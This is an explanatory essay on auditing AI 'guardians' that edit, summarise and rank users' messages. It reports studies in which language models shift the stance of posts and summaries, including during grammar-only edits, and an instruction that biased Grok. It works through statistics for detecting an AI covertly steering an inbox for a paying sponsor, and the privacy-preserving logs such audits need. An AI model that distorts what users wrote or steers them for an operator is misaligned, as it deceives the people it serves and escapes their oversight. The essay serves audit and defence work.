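### How far editing shifts meaning by accident

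Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this with short texts that people had written about 13 contested topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They asked nine language models from five families to turn each text into a post or improve it, with standing instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The shift is the difference:

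β = y − x

Here x is the original's score and y is the score of the AI's version. In one example, someone wrote, with a feminist hashtag, that trying to make the world better for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score from 0.704 to 0.965, a shift of 0.261.

These shifts weren't just random errors, because models from different families tended to lean the same way on a given topic. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, lists some of the shared directions: towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

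The main results leave out posts whose stance the AI reversed, because the writer would probably notice and not publish them. A guardian's user may never see the original, so they could miss the reversal. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the scoring software rated as in favour, and made the opposite change 0.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent proprietary model, did so 19% and 0.9% of the time. The software misjudges nearly one in five human-written posts about feminism, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

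The opinions a model expresses when asked are a poor predictor of the shifts it introduces. The correlation between the two was only moderate (0.41), and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions.

Small leans matter more when many people use the same AI. In the simplest version of the network model described earlier, the final shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off shift multiplied by:

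(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people give their own starting opinion, and m is the fraction of an opinion that the AI keeps. With the earlier values of λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. It reached 8.9 in simulations on a Twitter network of about 81,000 users, 60% of whom had an AI edit their posts. An auditor of a popular guardian therefore has reason to look for leans too small to matter much to one user. Detecting a lean one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many messages.

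These edits had no human edits to compare with. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 86 essays on self-driving cars, which students had written and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT. They gave the first drafts, with the same expert feedback the students had received, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction, even when the models were asked only to correct the grammar. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a statement that the perks did not outweigh the cons into one that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

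### Summaries change tone too

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small versions of Llama 3, and Phi-3 Mini) summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the models and both sets of texts. All four models are old by now, so the rate may not hold for 2026 systems.

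That figure measures how often the tone changed, which is different from a lean. Adding up the changes in each direction for the Amazon reviews gives this:

| Model | Summary more positive | Summary more negative | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 34.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries changed the tone of about one review in six, with almost no overall shift towards positive or negative. Phi-3 Mini's summaries shifted the tone towards negative, mostly by making positive reviews neutral. An auditor who only counted the summaries that changed a review's tone would miss this difference.

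Alessa and colleagues also split each source into thirds. About 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the opening third than to the middle third. An ordinary summary could lose a deadline from later in a landlord's letter this way, even if nobody had a reason to hide it.

A summary can also keep the facts but add an interpretation, which researchers call framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give the example of a story about donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported a study's finding, while the AI's said that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

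Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark contains 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, and a linguistics expert labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these rates to correct the totals. If the models label 60 of 100 summaries framed, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 77.8% + 0.4 × 16.3%, or about 53%.

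Human-written summaries of political news were framed at roughly the same rate, compared with 31% for health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, often exceeded these rates. Those models are dated as well, but the human figures would be a problem for any rule against framing, because people would often break it. The correction also works only for totals. More than one in five "framed" verdicts were wrong, so a verdict on a single summary is weak evidence in a dispute.

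*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models and found that their news summaries drifted towards the political centre. Grok 4 was by far the most ideologically expressive. A guardian built on a typical model might therefore routinely tone down strong views.

### Compare senders, not just versions

If toning down is normal, a softened complaint about the paying energy supplier proves little. The auditor should check whether the guardian softens those complaints more than others:

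D = average β for messages about the sponsor − average β for similar messages about other companies

Suppose β is now the change in an anger score that runs from 0 to 1. If the guardian lowers the score by 0.2 in every complaint, D is zero, even if the user dislikes the result. If it lowers the score by 0.3 in complaints about the supplier and by 0.2 in the rest, D is −0.1, and the guardian's general habit of softening can't explain the difference.

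This comparison needs many messages. Suppose a guardian changes the tone when summarising 22% of ordinary messages, close to the rate Alessa and colleagues found, and 30% of messages about the supplier. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 470 messages of each kind, according to the formula used earlier for the £20 offers. Collecting that many messages about the supplier would take about nine years at one a week.

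The choice of measure also matters. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how often each word appeared before and after editing, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3, while general revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that distorted meaning least, averaged 0.476. Like a diff, this measure detects heavy rewriting, but it would barely register the change from "ends" to "changes" in the supplier's letter.

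### How one instruction biased Grok

If a guardian AI favours one group of messages over another, we still need to explain why. Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of Grok is the best example of how to do this. X publishes the instructions behind its "Explain this post" feature, so the researchers could run it themselves. They took 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, and had Grok explain each post five times, in three short claims each time. GPT-5.4 then classified the 1,170 claims.

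When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it, compared with most of Grok's claims when a post opposed abortion. The estimated gap was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn and kept the other three. One guideline told Grok to give truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. No other guideline significantly increased the lean. The test used only posts from 2016 on one topic, so it doesn't show how Grok handles other subjects.

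A change log would have been enough to find the gap, but finding its cause took the original posts, the exact instructions and a working copy of the model. To do the same for a guardian, an auditor would need a record that can be replayed. Even then, removing each instruction in turn won't eliminate a bias that comes from training.

### Measuring movement in a ranking record

Order is easier to measure than meaning, because positions are already numbers. A rank correlation gives the agreement between two orders on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Spearman's version is:

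ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of messages and d is the difference between a message's two positions. In the steered energy inbox, the five messages moved by 4, 1, 1, 2 and 4 places. The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9, which means the guardian almost reversed the order of arrival.

This shows that the guardian rearranged the inbox, but not who gained. To find out who gained, the auditor can average the movements by sender or topic. Converting each position to a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom) makes long and short lists comparable. On that scale, the price comparison fell by 1, the supplier's letter and the friend's message each fell by 0.25, the dentist's reminder rose by 0.5 and the colleague's request rose by 1. Messages about energy fell by an average of 0.5. The movements in any list add up to zero, so a fall for energy may be a side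 effect of a rise for work, and the auditor should look at both.

One morning can't establish a pattern. In a random shuffle of five messages, the price comparison would come last one time in five.

Averages also ignore which messages appear side by side, such as irritating ones just before the landlord's email. Advani, Papotti and Asudeh (2023), in *Maximizing Neutrality in News Ordering*, developed a test for this with headlines. They score each pair by how likely one headline is to affect how people read the other, then combine the scores of nearby pairs into a neutrality rating for the whole order. They compare that rating with the ratings of random shuffles. If it lies λ standard deviations from the average of r shuffles, the chance of a random order being that extreme is at most about 1/λ² + 1/r. With 50 shuffles and a distance of five standard deviations, that bound is 6%.

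People have to score the pairs, which would be awkward with private mail. A random shuffle is also a poor standard for judging a guardian, because any useful ranking will differ from a random one.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose that, without steering, messages on one topic are spread evenly from the top of the list to the bottom. Their average position is 0.5, with a variance of 1/12. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a downward shift of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of messages needed is roughly:

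n = 7.84 × (1/12) / δ²

For a shift of 0.05, which is about ten places in a list of 200, this gives about 260 messages. At five a day, the auditor would wait 52 days.

That applies to a topic chosen in advance. An auditor who tests 100 topics must allow for false alarms, as with the paired accounts. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 100 and tests each topic at 0.05%, which raises the 7.84 in the formula to about 18.7.

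| Downward shift | One topic | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 260 messages, 52 days | 620 messages, 124 days |
| 0.10 | 65 messages, 13 days | 156 messages, about 31 days |
| 0.20 | 16 messages, about 4 days | 39 messages, about 8 days |

Large shifts are therefore quick to find, but small ones take months. The figures also assume that messages are independent. If messages on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises from 260 to about 470, which takes 94 days to collect. A landlord who writes once a month would take more than 21 years to send 260 emails.

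The average shift in position can hide a more harmful pattern. A guardian that moves every energy message down by ten places has the same average shift as one that moves a tenth of them down by 100 places and leaves the rest alone. The second guardian could choose the one offer in ten that would have led a customer to leave its sponsor. An auditor should examine the largest movements as well as the average.

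A statistically significant result is a reason to investigate further. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, a platform that fails the test is investigated for a possible violation rather than automatically found in violation.

### Which order to compare with

These movements are all measured from a reference order, and the choice of reference can determine the result. Here is the same steered inbox compared with three references. The last is the fixed rule suggested earlier as a limit on the guardian's powers.

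| Reference order | Rank correlation with the steered inbox |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | −0.9 |
| Newest first | 0.9 |
| Deadlines today, then contacts, then the rest | −0.5 |

If a newest-first list is the reference, the guardian seems to have done almost nothing except swap the friend's and the supplier's messages. An operator who could choose the reference afterwards would choose that one, so the auditor and the operator should agree on the reference beforehand.

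Arrival order has the advantage that a mail server can record it without any judgement. Twitter used it as the baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which compared personalised feeds with the reverse-chronological feeds of a randomly chosen control group that included nearly two million daily users. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. The experiment measured the effect of ranking but couldn't establish whether users would have wanted it. Users appoint a guardian to depart from arrival order, so a large departure is expected.

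The user's own rule comes closest to what steering means, because steering serves an end the user didn't choose. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) offers a similar standard, under which a system is neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in its results. If a guardian's aim is to put urgent messages first, a fee from an energy supplier is an external value. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) turn the idea into a test that compares a platform's filtered feed with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see. The platform fails if an auditor can statistically distinguish the two. They acknowledge that a user who likes conspiracy theories would have a baseline full of them.

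Few people write complete rules for their guardian. "Important things first" doesn't determine whether a dentist's reminder goes above a friend's complaint. When a rule doesn't settle a case like this, the auditor needs something else to judge the guardian's choice by.

A second ranker, with no sponsor, can fill the gap by sorting the same messages according to the user's stated wishes. It also makes the test much faster, because it can predict most of the legitimate movements. If the guardian's positions typically differ from the second ranker's by 0.1, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 31 messages (roughly six days) instead of 260.

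But the second ranker may lean the same way. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from different families and still shifted posts in similar directions, so agreement between two AIs is only weak evidence that neither is steering. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the US election, has a related limitation. It compared what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw with what politically balanced accounts saw. This comparison can reveal differences between groups of users, but it would miss a post that X promoted equally to everyone.

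### When a learned preference looks like steering

Even with a perfect reference order, the record may not reveal why a message moved. Suppose the guardian's final score for a message is:

s = u + b

Suppose a message's score is u + b, where u is an honest estimate of how much the user wants to see the message and b is a push that serves the operator. The landlord's email has a score of 0.40. The guardian may have correctly learned that this user doesn't want to see such emails, in which case u is 0.40 and b is zero. Or u may be 0.80 and b may be −0.40. The ranking record contains 0.40 in both cases. If the model absorbed both influences in training, the software may not contain a separate value of b to record.

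More data doesn't help an auditor tell steering from ordinary help. Another six months of records would only make the auditor more certain that the guardian moves the landlord's emails down the inbox.

A guardian can also learn the effects of steering as if they were the user's preferences. Suppose a user opens half of the energy offers shown at the top of the inbox and a tenth of those at the bottom. If the operator pushes every offer to the bottom for a month, a guardian trained on that month's behaviour learns that the user opens a tenth of energy offers, and keeps them at the bottom after the operator stops. Because this prediction rests on real behaviour, an auditor who looked only at the later records would find nothing wrong, even though the operator's earlier push produced that behaviour.

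Dates can help distinguish steering from ordinary help. If the user began ignoring energy offers in March and the offers moved down the list in April, a learned preference is a plausible explanation. It is less plausible if they moved down on the day the operator signed a contract with the supplier, though a software update that day could have had the same effect.

An experiment is more reliable because it can keep the user's behaviour fixed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes one run on X in November 2024, with 1,120 accounts controlled by AI agents. Each agent had one of 14 personas, which determined how it chose posts to like and accounts to follow. Some accounts with the same persona differed in the age, gender or location that X could see, so any systematic difference between their feeds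 began with X's response to that detail and not with a difference in taste.

### What pooling users can find

An auditor who combines many users' records can find evidence of broad steering sooner. With 1,000 users who each receive five energy messages a day, the auditor has 5,000 messages after one day. Those would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.011 if they were independent.

Pooling users fails when the guardian treats them differently. If it moves energy offers down for half its users and up by the same amount for the other half, the average shift is zero. Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern on X. Changing the visible age, gender or location had little effect on what X showed when averaged over all 14 personas, but the same change could increase or reduce a type of content for individual personas. About twice as many results for individual personas were significant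 as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them were false alarms, but tests on all the personas together also indicated that the effects differed between personas.

An auditor can look for steering by testing whether users' shifts vary more than chance would explain. But honest personalisation would also produce this variation, because a guardian is supposed to treat people differently.

Steering aimed at one person is very hard to detect in the pooled records of all users. If the guardian moves energy messages down by 0.05 for one user in 1,000, the average shift is 0.00005. Detecting that shift would take about 260 million messages, or more than 140 years at 5,000 a day. The same 260 messages as before would be enough in that user's own record, if the auditor knew whose record to examine. If the target is unknown, searching 1,000 users and 100 topics takes 100,000 tests. With the simple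 correction for multiple tests, each would need about 1,150 messages, or 230 days at five a day.

### What would settle a disputed case

Suppose the user of the energy inbox complains that the guardian held back the price comparison to protect the supplier, and the operator replies that this user never reads marketing. A change log can show that the guardian held the message until 17:40 and which rule it applied, but not whether the fee influenced the delay.

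To tell steering from ordinary help, the auditor needs a replayable record of the morning, with arrival and display times from someone other than the operator. The record must also include a dated history of the user's own settings and a copy of what the guardian had learned about the user by that morning, since its memory will have changed by the time anyone complains.

The decisive comparison is to rerun the morning with the paying supplier's name replaced by that of a rival that pays nothing, everywhere it appears, including the letter, the friend's message and the guardian's memory of the user. The user's habits, the saving and the deadline stay the same, so an honest guardian should act the same way.

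| What the auditor changes | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The display matches the record | The rerun is close enough to use |
| Paying supplier replaced by a rival | The offer appears at once | The guardian protects the paying supplier |
| Paying supplier replaced by a rival | The offer still waits | The supplier's identity doesn't explain the delay |
| Marketing rule removed | The offer appears at once | The rule caused the delay, and the settings should show who chose it |
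| Memory of the user removed | The offer appears at once | Something the guardian learned about the user contributed |

As with any rerun, the auditor should try many variations and decide in advance how large a difference counts. Reruns also solve the problem of rare messages, because software can generate 260 versions of a landlord's email in an afternoon, while collecting enough real ones would take 21 years. The results then apply only to emails like that one, not to everything the guardian does.

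The same method works for summaries. The auditor could have the guardian summarise the supplier's letter 100 times under each name and count how often it leaves out the extra £28 a month. If the guardian leaves it out 90 times for the paying supplier and 20 times for the rival, ordinary carelessness accounts for 20 of the paying supplier's omissions but not the other 70.

Replacing a name can reveal steering only when the operator's interest is tied to a name. The tenant who closes the app after hearing from the landlord is a harder case. The guardian might hide the landlord's emails because the tenant seems to prefer not to see them, or because hiding them keeps the tenant subscribed. The same behaviour fits both explanations, so rerunning the morning's messages can't show which is right. It would help if the operator disclosed the training objective, but it would be simpler to ask the tenant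 whether to hold the landlord's emails. If the tenant says no, any later delay breaks that instruction, and the times of an email's arrival and delivery are enough to prove it.

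## What detailed logs cost in storage and privacy

The record that would settle the dispute over the price comparison takes up very little storage. Its main drawback is the risk to privacy, because it contains almost everything the user has received and much of what the guardian has inferred about them.

### A year of logs for one user

The table assumes a user who receives 200 items a day, or 73,000 a year. It covers only uncompressed text. One MB is a million bytes.

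| What the log keeps | Assumption | Storage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 50 bytes per item | 3.7 MB |
| Labels | 1 byte per item | 0.07 MB |
| Full rankings | 100 bytes per item, all 200 items, saved 50 times a day | 365 MB |
| Original and displayed texts | 4 KB per item for both together | 292 MB |
| The guardian's memory of the user | 100 KB, saved once a day | 37 MB |

A logged verdict fits into 50 bytes because it needs eight for the time, eight for the item number, one for the verdict itself and 32 for the hash. The 4 KB for the two texts holds about 670 words. The entries in the table total about 697 MB, which most phones could hold.

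The rankings take up more than half of this storage, although they contain no message text. Saving them 10 times a day instead of 50 would free 292 MB, as much as deleting all the message text.

Those rankings also mostly repeat the ones before them. If a message arrives and nothing else changes, the log needs only one record of where the guardian put it. At 100 bytes per message and 200 messages a day, that is 7.3 MB a year. The guardian would have to log any later change in a message's score too, or an auditor couldn't rebuild the order.

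If one item in ten came with a 1 MB attachment, copying the attachments would add 7.3 GB a year, about ten times everything in the table. A guardian that doesn't alter attachments can log a 32-byte hash of each one and leave the file in the mailbox. The design choice that affects storage most is whether to copy material that is already in the log or available to an auditor elsewhere.

Replaying a decision also requires the model, but users can share one copy. A model with 12 billion parameters takes 24 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a year of weekly versions takes about 1.2 TB for all users together. A guardian that retrained its model separately for each user would need to store separate versions for each of them.

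### The bill for 100 million users

At 292 MB per user, the texts of 100 million users come to about 29 PB a year (a petabyte is a million GB). Toor, of the storage vendor Cloudian, gives Amazon's standard US prices for 2026 as $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 above that. Keeping 29 PB at those prices costs about $614,000 a month, or $7.4 million a year, which is 7.4 cents per user.

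Storing the full 697 MB would cost about $17.6 million a year, or 18 cents per user. These figures assume that the operator always holds the last 12 months of logs. The first year would cost about half as much because the log starts empty.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges for requests, retrieval, data transfer and replication as well as storage. If writing to the log costs half a cent per thousand requests, saving each user's 200 daily items separately would cost $36.5 million a year, about five times as much as storing the texts. Sending one batch per user each night would cost about $180,000.

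Amazon's slowest archive costs about a twentieth as much as its standard storage. But Amazon charges for at least 180 days even if the customer deletes a file sooner, so the archive is a poor place for messages that someone may ask the operator to erase.

A company that charges for its guardian could afford any of these sums. An operator with a free product might object to paying $17.6 million, though it could avoid most of that by keeping the log on users' phones.

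### A copy of someone's correspondence

A mailbox already holds nearly all of someone's email. A replayable record adds their posts and their messages from other AIs, puts everything in one place, and may keep messages after the user has deleted them.

It also contains something no mailbox has, a history of how the user responds. Here is one invented line from such a record:

| Message | Shown | User's response | Guardian's memory afterwards |
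|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord: "Your rent is 12 days late" | 21:30 | Read for 4 seconds, closed the app | "Avoids messages about money in the evening" |

Stolen mail would reveal that a tenant's rent was late, but the guardian's detailed log would also show a scammer when the tenant was least likely to read a demand for money carefully. The guardian needs this kind of information to be useful, and an auditor needs it to tell whether the guardian was helping the tenant or steering them, so removing it would defeat the log's purpose.

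Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect, keep and redact evidence, not as part of what makes a system auditable. But redaction can make a rule impossible to check. If the operator removes amounts of money from the log to protect the tenant, an auditor cannot tell whether the guardian left an amount out of a summary.

Much of the record is about other people. The friend who complained about the energy supplier wrote only to the user, but the log also makes the complaint available to the guardian, its operator and a future auditor. Even if the friend had used a messaging app that deletes messages after a day, the log would have kept the complaint. The user can consent to this for themselves but not for the friend.

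People have already objected to software that keeps detailed records of what they see. In 2024 Microsoft had to overhaul Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots, after complaints about its privacy and security.

### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. This can conflict with an append-only log, which is designed to make erasure detectable. Suppose the friend asks the operator to delete the complaint, and the text is in entry 3 of a hash chain. Deleting the text would make the chain fail verification, just as tampering would, but keeping the text may break the law.

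The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this conflict in July 2026 in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines cover blockchains, which are append-only databases that many parties copy and maintain together. Part of the guidelines does not apply to blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself, and a guardian's log would be closer to those. But the EDPB says such an organisation must still assess whether it needs a blockchain for personal data, and that the protective measures could be useful to it.

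Under the EDPB's guidelines, an operator can't excuse a breach of the GDPR by arguing that deletion is technically impossible, and it shouldn't assume that it may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. If nobody planned for deletion at the start, the operator may have to delete the whole blockchain. The EDPB therefore advises keeping the personal data elsewhere and putting only a proof of its existence on the chain.

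Correcting a mistake can be easier, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes cancel an earlier one. A guardian that had wrongly labelled a message "delayed" could therefore add a correction.

The friend's request might fail, because the GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure, including for data that someone needs for a legal claim, and the user might want the complaint as evidence against the operator. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. That exemption would probably cover a user who kept the log only on their own phone, but it would not cover the company running the guardian.

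The law is less clear about what remains after deletion. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the EDPB for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous. The question became more important after the EU's top court ruled on whether coded data are still personal data when held by someone who can't decode them. The EDPB announced separate guidelines on anonymisation at the same time, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

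### Salted commitments

Storing a hash of each message instead of its text does not protect short or predictable messages. Suppose someone with access to the log knows that the dentist's reminders read "Reminder: [day], [time]." With seven days and 96 quarter-hours in each, there are only 672 possible messages. A laptop can hash all of them in a fraction of a second, and the one whose hash matches the log reveals the appointment. The EDPB considers plain hashes generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain.

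A salted commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number, the salt:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the message, r is the salt, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. It works like this:

1. The phone draws a new 32-byte salt for each message.
2. It calculates c and sends only c to the log. The message and the salt stay on the phone.
3. If there is a dispute, the user gives the auditor the message and the salt. The auditor recalculates c and checks that it matches the log.
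4. To erase the message, the user deletes the text and the salt. The log still contains c, so the chain remains intact.

The snoop would now have to guess the salt as well as the appointment, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. The guardian would make two commitments per item, one to the original and one to the displayed version, which would add 4.7 MB a year.

The EDPB goes further and describes "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. A common example is the Pedersen commitment:

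C = gᵐ × hʳ

This calculation takes place in a large finite group, where g and h are fixed public values and m is the message's hash, written as a number. For every possible m, some value of r gives the same C, so C fits every message equally well. But anyone who knew the mathematical relationship between g and h could later claim to have committed to a different message, so the operator shouldn't choose g and h.

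Both kinds of commitment still reveal that a message existed and when the phone logged it, and they don't erase the copies held by the sender or the mail server. Whoever holds the salts can destroy evidence. If the operator held them, it could delete the salt for the landlord's email and claim that someone had asked for erasure. It is safer for the user to hold the salts and for the log to record the date of each deletion.

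### Keys that the user can destroy

With commitments, the only readable copy of the log is on the phone, so it is lost if the phone breaks. Encryption lets the user keep a backup with the operator. The phone encrypts each entry with a separate 32-byte key, uploads the encrypted text and keeps the key. A year's keys take up only 2.3 MB. The user can erase an entry by destroying its key.

If the friend asked to have everything they had written erased, destroying keys one by one would be tedious. The phone could instead use one key for each sender's messages and a separate key for the guardian's notes about the user. It would then need to destroy only the friend's key, although any later summary that mentioned the friend would remain.

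Apple already destroys keys in this way on a larger scale. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the Apple servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Each server creates new random keys for its storage whenever it restarts and doesn't save the old ones, so any data left there becomes unreadable.

Encrypted entries still reveal their length and time. Someone who can't read a 60-byte reply at 02:10 can still learn something about the person who received it. Padding every entry to 4 KB would hide most differences in length but use more storage.

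Destroying a key also doesn't help if someone copied it earlier, perhaps through a phone backup. The EDPB warns that even excellent encryption will eventually be breakable if the data stay available indefinitely. It counts encrypted personal data as personal data, and advises against putting even the encrypted form on a blockchain. The operator should therefore keep the encrypted texts in ordinary storage, where it can delete them, and put only commitments in the append-only log.

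### Showing one entry

When the user complains about the landlord's email, they can show the auditor that one log entry without disclosing the other 72,999. A Merkle proof links the entry to the root hash that someone outside the company already holds.

A year's 73,000 entries need a tree with 17 levels (2¹⁷ = 131,072), compared with eight for a day's 200. The user therefore sends the auditor the entry and at most 17 other hashes, which the IETF, an internet standards body, calls a copath in its draft standard for such logs. The auditor hashes the entry, hashes the result with the first of these, hashes that result with the second, and continues to the top of the tree. If the final result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the operator sent out that root.

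The proof contains 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a total of 544 bytes. WhatsApp (2023) uses hashes of the same length in its log of users' encryption keys.

The first of the 17 hashes usually belongs to the neighbouring entry. If that entry is the dentist's reminder and the log uses plain hashes, the auditor investigating the landlord can guess the appointment, so every entry needs its own salt. The proof also reveals the entry's place in the log, and so roughly how many items the user had received by then.

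The user chooses what to disclose, which protects privacy but can mislead the auditor. Someone with a grievance could show the three occasions when the guardian delayed the landlord's emails and leave out the 30 when it didn't. To check a claim about a pattern, the auditor needs either every entry from a period or a sample that neither side chose.

### Random samples

Keeping only a sample of messages can cut the text in the log by 99%, but the guardian must not know in advance which messages the auditor will see. For example, the phone can commit to every entry during the day. At midnight the auditor publishes a random number, and the phone hashes it with each entry number. The phone keeps the text of entries whose hashes fall in the lowest 1% of possible values and deletes the rest.

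A random 1% sample would hold about 730 items a year and take up 2.9 MB. If the guardian steered 300 messages, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it steered only the landlord's email, the chance would be 1%.

Samples are more useful when they cover many users. The earlier test for biased summaries needed about 470 messages about the paying supplier. If each user receives one such message a week, a 1% sample would collect about 520 a year from a thousand users, but only about one every two years from a single user.

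Sampling makes it unlikely that an auditor will read any particular medical letter, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the person whose letter is sampled. The phone could ask the user before sharing each sampled message, but users would probably refuse most often for sensitive messages, and the audit would then miss a guardian that steered only those.

### Noisy totals

An auditor may not need anyone's messages to find steering that affects many users. Each phone can check its own log to see, for example, whether the guardian placed the paying supplier's messages above its rivals' this month, and add some randomness to the result before sending it.

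In the simplest version, the phone gives the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer with probability ¼. If t is the share of phones whose true answer is yes, the share that report yes is:

q = ¾t + ¼(1 − t) = ¼ + ½t

The auditor estimates the true share of yes answers, t, from the reported share, q, using t = 2q − ½. If 27.5% of phones report yes, the true share is about 5%. A single yes is weak evidence, because the true answer would be no for about 86% of the phones that report yes. With 10,000 phones, the estimate will usually be within about 1.8 percentage points of the truth, but with 100 it could be off by 17.

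This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a result. The parameter ε measures that limit. Here, one phone is at most three times as likely as another to send a yes, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate totals.

The protection weakens with repetition. If the phone answered the same question every day with fresh randomness, anyone who saw a month of answers could be almost certain of the true answer. The phone should either reuse its first noisy answer or stop answering after a fixed number of questions.

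Noisy totals can't reveal steering aimed at one person, because they are designed to hide what happened to any one person. They also depend on software that reports accurately. If the operator's own app calculated the answers, it could falsely report that no rival's message was ever out of place, and the randomness would make the false report harder to detect.

### WhatsApp's and Apple's secure servers

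A phone may be too weak to summarise long threads or rerun a disputed decision. A server with secure hardware can do this work instead, and in principle the company that owns the server can't read the messages.

According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a phone requesting a message summary first obtains an anonymous credential and connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The server then sends an attestation, a statement signed by its processor that lists the hashes of the software it is running. The phone checks the hashes against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If they match, the phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the protected part of the server can use. The server returns the summary and keeps nothing once the session is over.

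Apple does something similar with its servers. It publishes hashes of all their code in an append-only log and promises to release the software itself within 90 days. Its devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log.

These public logs are records of software and contain no messages or summaries. For a guardian, the difference is important:

| Question | WhatsApp's public log | Apple's public log |
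|---|---|---|
| Which software could the server run? | Yes, by hash | Yes, by hash |
| Can researchers inspect the programs? | Eligible researchers can | Yes |
| What instructions did the AI model receive? | Only a hash | Not for individual requests |
| What did the user's messages say? | No | No |
| What did the AI model write? | No | No |

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security firm's review of the WhatsApp summaries, also lists hashes of the model's prompts among the logged items. Meta keeps the prompts and models private. If a prompt included an instruction to play down complaints about a sponsor, its hash would appear in the log like any other, and outsiders couldn't read the instruction. An auditor who later obtained the prompt could still use the hash to prove which version Meta had used.

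WhatsApp and Apple both let the user keep a more detailed record. A WhatsApp user can turn on a report, which is off by default, containing the messages sent for processing, the responses and the attestation. This is the closest existing equivalent of a replayable record, but it lacks the prompt and the model. It also uses the latest available version of each message and redacts any that are no longer available. This protects the privacy of a friend who has deleted a message, but an auditor may be unable to see what the AI originally summarised.

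Apple offers a report of the requests its devices send to its servers. The report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or up to seven days, according to Apple's support page for Macs. A user who discovered a missed deadline two weeks later would need to have exported the report in time.

Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed secure hardware's protections under some conditions. The processor maker AMD doesn't guarantee protection against certain attacks, including some in which an attacker infers secrets from how a program uses the processor's memory. Users must also trust AMD and Nvidia, whose chips do the checking.

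The software around the chips can fail too. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and reported several high-severity problems. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the server software to confirm what was in it, and the system didn't enforce the log's separation between types of component. The October 2026 version of Meta's paper describes checks on that separation. The audit also reported a low-severity problem: an observer could see the size of the AI's output and so tell a long summary from a short one.

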